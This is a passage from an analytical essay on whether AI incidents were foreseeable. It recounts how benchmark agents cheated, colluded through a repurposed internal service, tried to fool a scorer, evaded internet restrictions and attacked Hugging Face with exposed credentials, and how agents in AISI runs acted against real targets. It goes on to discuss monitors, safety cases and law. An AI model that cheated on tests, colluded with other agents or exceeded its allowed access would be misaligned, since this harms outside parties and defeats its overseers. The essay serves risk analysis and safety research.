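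### Agents in an open environment

Nobody can tell from a list of texts what each one will do, because the same command may delete a file on one computer and have no effect on another. An agent's text reaches programs, websites and other agents through its tools, often in an open environment such as the live internet, where nobody has fixed or listed the objects and users in advance. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* notes an "increasing blurring of boundaries" between AI systems and their surroundings, including their users and the web.

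Kauffman and Roli's work supports treating the agent and its surroundings as one system. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, they extend the claim that uses cannot be listed from the biosphere to "technological evolution". The internet is part of technology, so if they are right, an agent on the internet belongs to an unprestatable system even if the agent's model is prestatable. In October 2025, *Predictability of Complex Systems* asked whether systems made entirely of interacting AI agents would produce new unpredictable phenomena. The incidents of July 2026 provide some evidence on this question.

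### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack began during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible.

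Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Through a shared internal service that supplied software, they noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and they began using the service as a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack.

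The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could probably have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

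OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry. METR looked almost entirely at the week of July 7 to 13. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are probably about right, but their explanation of the agents' motives is less certain.

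### What people had described beforehand

Whether anyone could have foreseen the July 11 attack on Hugging Face depends on how we describe it. We can describe it as a kind of event, such as "an agent leaves its test environment", or as an instance, meaning one particular event with all its details.

People had already described nearly every kind of event in this case. In 1973, Butler Lampson explained how a supposedly isolated program can leak information through channels not meant for communication. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1-preview, given a hacking challenge that was accidentally broken, had got the answer through a mistake in the test system's setup. In February 2025, a Cooperative AI Foundation report listed collusion as one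 of three main ways groups of AI agents could go wrong.

METR itself published a report on misbehaving agents in May 2026. According to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents the METR report analyzed involved deception.

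The details are another matter.

| Kind of event | Earlier description | Detail that was apparently new in July | What made the detail hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cheat on a test | Reward hacking (2016) | They tried to fool a check that did not exist | Nobody knew what the agents would believe about the scorer |
| Isolated agents communicate | Unintended channels (1973) | A software service became a message board for 1,200 agents | The agents found a new use for an existing service |
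| Agents work together against their instructions | Collusion (2025) | Some agents risked their own scores to help the group | The behavior depended on many agents interacting |
| Agents act outside their assigned task | o1-preview (2024) | They attacked Hugging Face | The route depended on login details that someone had left exposed |

### Foreseeable but not foreseen

OpenAI had better information than anyone who relied on published lists. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behavior back to May, more than two months before the attack. According to METR, OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and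 that one had gained administrator access to the shared software service on June 26.

METR did not check these earlier events. But a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so its admission is fairly strong evidence. A forecaster at OpenAI with access to these records could have predicted on July 7 that some agents would try to communicate again. OpenAI's technical report also finds that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so a way to recognize it already existed.

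The agents also set up more than one board. METR found that an earlier one had appeared about five hours before the one that became popular. Like the independent evolution of flagellar motors, the repeats suggest that the conditions made this outcome likely and that it wasn't a freak accident, although these agents ran on closely related models and some shared the same task.

A developer might miss the danger partly because testing agents one at a time gives little information about how they behave in a group. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board. A developer who tested 1,000 isolated agents would have a 90% chance of seeing no board. If she ran 30,000 at once, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would start a board, which the others could then find. Of the 533 agents that had been on the OpenAI board for at least four hours when the attack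 began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, so a developer who had only asked them whether such an attack was allowed might have misjudged what they would do.

The kinds of event involved seem to have been foreseeable but not foreseen, at least by OpenAI. The missing-information view explains most of the failure, because OpenAI had the relevant facts in its records or could have found them by checking whether the tasks were possible.

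### Unforeseeable in detail

The best case for a deeper kind of surprise comes from a distinction that the agents invented. Agents that had already seen an improperly obtained answer thought the scorer would disqualify them, and called themselves "poisoned". Other agents then pressed them to volunteer for experiments that might ruin their own runs, arguing that they had nothing left to lose. To predict which agents would volunteer, a forecaster needed to know which ones were poisoned. That mattered only because the agents had read about the benchmark and formed a false belief about how OpenAI was scoring them.

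This resembles Kauffman's account of evolution, in which a lineage's history makes a new variable relevant. But Kauffman makes the stronger claim that nobody could have stated the variable beforehand, which isn't true here. Any examiner might ask whether the agent had already seen the answer. The forecaster could have put that question on a list, though she would have had little reason to pick it out from thousands of others.

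It is also doubtful that the message board was a new use in Kauffman's sense. If it was, AI agents did what Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman thought only organisms could do. It seems more likely that the agents applied a known idea to an unfamiliar service, since people had written about unintended channels for half a century. The view that only organisms find new uses could then survive, but the event would have been prestatable and still surprised one of the world's leading AI companies.

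Rubin and colleagues' point about goals only partly fits the evidence. The agents were pursuing a passing score, the objective OpenAI had set, but some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers" but did not study how this inclination arose. Training may have produced it, in which case the goal still came from outside the agents.

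Other details depended on accidents. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face on the internet, and a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR doesn't know. Random choices within the models could have changed which agent found what, and when. None of this requires an undecidable question, since everything happened within a few days. Someone with copies of the models, the random numbers they used and the complete state of every system they reached could have simulated much of the week, so these accidents don't show that the details were structurally unpredictable. Nobody at OpenAI had all of that information, and the simulation would also have had to include the people whose actions affected those systems.

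### The AI Security Institute's runs

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents misbehaved in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI reports that its staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the runs covered two challenges, the attempts failed, and there was no known harm.

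The AI Security Institute had already been studying loss of control. An earlier edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on the risk and tracks how well models do on simplified versions of self-replication. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the July runs showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and were more severe than the institute had anticipated. Identifying the risk had not enabled the institute to predict how bad an incident in its own tests might be. Taleb likewise criticizes forecasts that give the probability of an event without its size.

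The institute's choices made the runs more dangerous than ordinary use. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had switched off some of the developers' cybersecurity safeguards and had given the agents internet access as a "deliberate part" of the test. In both incidents, the testers had told agents to hack something and had weakened the safeguards. *AI and World Models* (2026) may be right that testers can never extrapolate safely from a set of test cases to all possible uses, so people will keep discovering unsafe "corners", but neither of these incidents happened in an obscure one.

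A rate of 8% is also easy to detect. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, 50 runs would have been about 99% likely to include at least one case. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and it must have differed between models, because most of the incidents came from an agent that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The rate was ordinary missing information, but collecting it was dangerous. To learn how often agents would target real people on the live internet, the institute would have had to give them the chance. It could have used a sealed imitation of the internet instead, but agents might have behaved differently there, and the imitation would have lacked any opportunity that the staff didn't think to include.

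### Allowing for hindsight

An event looks easier to foresee once people know that it happened. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a 19th-century war between British and Gurkha forces and estimated the chances of several outcomes. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it more likely, even when asked to ignore what they knew.

An explanation can seem obvious in hindsight and still be wrong, as happened with early accounts of the Hugging Face attack. On July 29, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A commentator could easily have claimed that anyone should have seen this coming. A month later, METR concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly looking for information about the scorer.

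We also can't judge the warning signs without counting false alarms, as with Sornette's forecasts of financial crashes. If OpenAI's staff saw three alarming events before the attack and almost none at other times, they should have acted on them. If they saw hundreds of similar events every month that led to nothing, the three would have been hard to pick out, although a breakout from a test environment deserves attention even if no attack follows.

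Broad descriptions worsen hindsight bias. "An AI system does something its developers did not intend" fits every incident in this section and would have fitted almost any other. Lampson's description of unintended channels and Amodei's of reward hacking are more specific, but OpenAI could not have worked out from either which service to isolate.

### Testing hazard lists

A fairer test would start with a list of hazards that someone publishes before a system's release and can't change afterwards. When incidents occur, judges who had no part in writing the list decide which entry each one fits, if any. The share of incidents that fit no entry is an estimate of how often the list fails. The judges should also sort plausible invented incidents, mixed in with the real ones and unlabeled, to check whether the list is too vague.

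Suppose 47 of 50 real incidents fit the list. If 46 of 50 invented incidents also fit, the list is so broad that matching the real ones means little. If only 20 of the invented incidents fit, the list did pick out the kinds of event that were going to happen. The organizers would also have to report how many listed hazards never occurred, since a list of 10,000 entries could match most incidents just by being long.

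If many incidents fit nothing on the list, that would show the list was incomplete, but not that a complete one was impossible. An incident would support Kauffman's stronger claim if the judges could not describe it at all in the language available when the list came out. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet this standard, because METR describes it with familiar terms such as "message board", "recruiter" and "scorer", even if the agents used some terms of their own.

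Replays could show how much of an incident was accidental. A developer could restart agents from saved copies of a model in a sealed environment, just as Lenski's laboratory could restart evolution from frozen bacteria. If a message board appeared in 90 of 100 replays, its appearance in July was not a fluke, but if it appeared in only one, the developer was unlucky. However, METR had no access to the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the model either.

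The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists other questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including whether misbehavior emerged suddenly and whether specific training runs reinforced it. In its August inquiry, OpenAI did not ask METR to study how the behavior arose in training. Knowing this would help investigators distinguish a gradual trend, which the company could have extrapolated, from a sudden change without warning. It would help less with details that depended on the outside world. For example, investigators could not learn from even a perfect replay of the agents how likely someone was to leave working login details where the agents could find them.

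## How to act when an event cannot be ruled out

A developer deciding whether to switch on an agent can't wait for philosophers to settle which of its failures are structurally unpredictable. Often she knows only that a disaster "cannot be ruled out", a phrase people use for three different situations.

An event may be *merely possible*, meaning only that its description contains no contradiction. In this sense, it is possible that gravity will stop tomorrow. An event may be *not yet excluded*, as when a householder smells gas and can't rule out a leak until an engineer tests the pipes. Or it may be *impossible to exclude*, because no evidence anyone could obtain would settle whether it will happen. For example, if Moore's idealized particle never enters region A, a forecaster who relies on a single algorithm may never be able to establish that.

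The mere possibility of an event is no reason to act, because it applies to every course of action. It makes sense to look for evidence and be careful in the meantime if the event might still be ruled out, but if it cannot be ruled out even in principle, waiting for evidence is pointless and the decision has to rest on what is at stake. Both sides in an argument can exploit the ambiguity of "cannot be ruled out". An opponent of a new product can present a mere possibility as a real danger, and a company that never ran a test can claim that nobody could have answered the question.

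### OpenAI's statement about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

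OpenAI had not yet ruled out the danger. It had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinions, and was still testing. In the meantime, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning wherever Astra ran as an agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety rules, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if nobody plans to release it.

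Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model does meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

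Such evidence can establish an ability more easily than exclude one. A single successful break-in shows that the model is capable of it, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the threshold, so it does accept repeated failure as enough to judge that a model falls below it, though not as proof.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and it warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. These drawbacks seem modest given that the danger turned out to be real.

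### Precaution and ruin

Precaution is harder to justify when no test will settle whether an event can happen. In 2014 Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors argued that some losses should not be weighed in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If an action might cause ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, they argued that it should be blocked until its proposers show that it is safe.

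Part of their reasoning is about repetition. Suppose that a society accepts a series of gambles, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin. Each one looks reasonable by itself. The chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is about 37% after 1,000 gambles and less than 1% after 5,000. A gambler who loses some money can win it back in later rounds, but after ruin there are no later rounds. The conclusion does depend on the risk staying roughly constant. If people learn from each gamble and halve the risk every time, the total over an endless series stays below 0.2%.

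Critics reply that every option, including doing nothing, can cause unforeseeable harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in the early 2000s that a strong precautionary principle would paralyze anyone who followed it, because it forbids every course of action. Blocking a genetically modified crop may prevent an ecological disaster but may also deprive children of a vitamin the crop would have supplied. OpenAI makes a similar, self-interested point when it says models like Astra should help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

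Taleb and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They said their principle doesn't apply to crossing a road, which might kill you but can't kill everyone. That answers the objection for everyday risks, but not for cases in which inaction could also be ruinous, such as a decision not to develop a technology that would have stopped a pandemic. Their better reply is that old practices have a long record of not destroying the world, while new ones that spread everywhere at once have no such record. But a track record is evidence about how likely ruin is, so when they appeal to it, they are comparing the chances of ruin under different options rather than relying on the mere possibility of ruin.

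Sunstein's objection is correct about mere possibility, which can't favor either side. But precaution can still guide a choice, because people could lose far more under one option than under another.

### A threshold instead of a probability

Suppose that a company can deploy an AI agent in one of two ways. Option A gives it wide access to the company's systems and is worth 100 if all goes well, but some harm that nobody has listed could cost 10,000. Option B restricts the agent. It is worth 90, and the most that an unlisted harm could cost is 100. Let p be the chance of such a harm, and assume for now that it is the same for both. The expected values are

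A: 100 − 10,000p

B: 90 − 100p

and B is better whenever 9,900p is more than 10, which means whenever p is above about 0.1%.

| Chance of an unlisted harm | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 89.99 |
| 0.05% | 95 | 89.95 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 89.9 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 89.5 |
| 5% | −400 | 85 |

The manager doesn't need to know whether p, the probability of the catch-all, is 0.5% or 5%, because B is better either way. She only has to judge whether p is above or below 0.1%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. A clean test record won't easily show that p is below 0.1%. By the three-over-n rule, she would need about 3,000 independent trials that resemble real use, all without a failure.

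If she estimates that p is between 0.05% and 0.5%, the threshold falls within her range. Choosing B when p is 0.05% leaves her about 5 worse off, while choosing A when p is 0.5% leaves her almost 40 worse off. She should therefore choose B unless she has a good reason to favor the lower end of the range.

The result depends much more on the sizes of the losses than on the assumption that both options have the same p. Even if the restricted agent were ten times as likely to cause an unlisted harm, the threshold would only rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. The restricted agent would have to be 100 times as likely to cause one before A was always better. By contrast, the threshold would be 1.1% if A could lose only 1,000, and 0.01% if it could lose 100,000. As A's possible loss grows without limit, the threshold shrinks towards zero. If the possible losses from both options grow without limit, the calculation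 gives no answer, and Taleb's opponents are right that somebody has to judge which ruin is more likely.

The manager can sometimes know the maximum loss from a harm she can't describe, because what she has put at risk limits the loss. Someone who goes out with £100 in cash and nothing else of value can't have more than £100 stolen, whatever method the thief uses. An agent's losses are harder to limit, and most of the work of implementing option B is in limiting them.

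### Limiting damage whatever causes it

Writers on risk have long recommended managing the size of an outcome rather than its probability when nobody can forecast the event. Spitz and Desbiey, for example, give this advice to insurers and other organizations in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*. For AI agents, the main measures are narrow permissions, reversibility, staged release and monitoring. None requires a forecast of what will go wrong, but each relies on an assumption that could be false.

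Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach. An agent with no internet connection can't attack a stranger's website, whether its motive is a false belief about a scorer or something nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Relying on narrow permissions assumes that someone knows every way out and everything each permission allows. The designers of the service that became July's message board presumably hadn't thought of that use when they gave agents access to it.

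Reversibility limits how long damage lasts. If an agent deletes a customer database, an engineer can restore last night's copy without knowing why the agent did it. But she has to notice before the damage reaches the backups, and some harms cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a leaked medical record or a model that strangers have downloaded.

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few people, watches what happens, and then gives it to more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

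But a small stage will probably miss rare failures and those that arise only when many agents interact. David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned from OpenAI, has a more basic objection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his view that releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. His objection is decisive if the first failure could be ruinous, since nobody could learn from it. If a company can survive and repair the failures, periodic small ones may be the least damaging way to discover what the list left out.

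Monitoring limits how far a failure goes. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and halt any that look unauthorized. These monitors have to recognize the behavior as bad and act before the damage is done. They also depend on the model's reasoning being honest, because a model that cheats without writing down its intention is harder to catch. A monitor could also flag anything unusual, which would cover some behavior that nobody has described but would also raise false alarms. If it flagged 1% of a million ordinary actions, someone would have 10,000 to review.

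OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on thresholds of ability and not cross the first of them until they can reliably monitor a model's behavior (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). One of its suggested measures of ability is perplexity, which is calculated directly from a model's loss in predicting text. Developers forecast loss better than any other quantity, so they would know roughly when they were approaching a threshold, though not what new behavior lay beyond it. The proposal doesn't require them to know that in advance.

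Companies combine such measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures independently, only 0.1% of failures get past all three. But if 5% of failures can get past every safeguard, adding more safeguards won't bring the total below 5%. An agent skilled at finding weaknesses might use that skill to defeat several safeguards, so the assumption of independence needs testing most.

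### Is the hazard list complete?

A developer can present these measures, and the evidence that they work, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to use them to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release.

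Much of a typical safety case lists hazards and explains why each is under control. Even if every explanation is correct, the case can fail because of a hazard that isn't on the list. So the developer must also argue that the list is complete, and it isn't obvious what would count as evidence for that.

After a summer of incidents at the company, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training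 AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists "residual risk completeness" among the guidelines' headings and says he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern". He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

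An engineer can list the routes by which harm could occur, which is better than listing whatever causes come to mind. To argue that a training run can't harm outsiders, she has to show that nothing can leave the computers except by certain routes, and that each one is closed. A list of cables, accounts and services is much easier to check than a list of reasons an agent might attack someone. The list can still be wrong, as OpenAI learned in September, when an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Some harm also needs no technical route, for example if an employee trusts a flawed program that the model wrote and installs it elsewhere.

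She can also estimate how much the list leaves out. Ecologists count fish by catching and marking some, and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate undiscovered faults. Suppose that one team lists 40 hazards, and another, working separately, lists 30, of which 24 are also on the first list. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 30 hazards are 60% of the total, so there are about

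30 / 0.6 = 50

hazards in all. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four that neither team found. Two teams with the same training and the same blind spots will overlap too much, however, and the estimate will then be too low. It also says nothing about hazards that no team of this kind could find.

A small change to one step in OpenAI's guidelines could provide such an estimate. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a "dissent report", looking for holes in the safety case and assessing the risk separately. Someone who starts from the finished case will tend to examine the hazards it mentions. If the dissenter listed hazards before reading the case, the overlap between her list and the hazards in the case could be used to make the estimate.

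Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. This is a sensible response to the completeness problem because it treats the list as the best one so far and sets out in advance what to do when the list turns out to be wrong. The guidelines are less convincing on monitoring because, as 卜 describes them, the monitors have to catch *known* types of misbehavior. They may therefore miss a hazard that isn't on the list.

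A good safety case for one version of a model may not cover the next. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra in none. But OpenAI shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the new model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. These were different tests, so the results don't measure a single trait, but they are a reason not to assume that good behavior carries over from one version to the next.

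### What "reasonably foreseeable" covers in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't require a complete list of risks. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse that may result from interaction with other AI systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act's definition of systemic risk likewise includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on society.

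The word "reasonably" makes the test objective. Lawyers usually take it to mean what a competent company in the same position should have foreseen, so the standard covers foreseeable events even if nobody at the company foresaw them. Warnings like those OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face would count against a company, although it is less clear how far the Act applies to tests before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company assesses systemic risk under the Act, covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

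The Act doesn't specify how detailed the foresight has to be. British decisions in ordinary accident cases don't bind EU courts, but they show how a court might answer this question. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords still held the workers' employer liable because the kind of harm, a child being burned by a lamp, was foreseeable.

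In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The heat had set off a chemical reaction in the cover that nobody then knew about. The Court of Appeal decided that the employer wasn't liable, because nobody could have foreseen an eruption. The judges might have held the employer liable if they had described the danger more broadly, as "burns from hot liquid", so the outcome depends heavily on how a court describes the event.

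The duty to identify foreseeable risks beforehand doesn't cover AI harms that no reasonable provider could have foreseen, but some of the Act's other duties may still help. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button, which works whatever has gone wrong. Providers must also collect information about such systems in use and assess any further risks it reveals. After the first incident of a new kind, another is foreseeable, and companies have to plan for it.

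The EU's 2024 directive on defective products, which covers software, lets people harmed by the first incident claim compensation without proving that the producer was careless. But producers can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defense in some circumstances. Where it remains, and nobody has bought insurance that covers causes the policy doesn't name, the victims of an unforeseeable defect bear the loss themselves.
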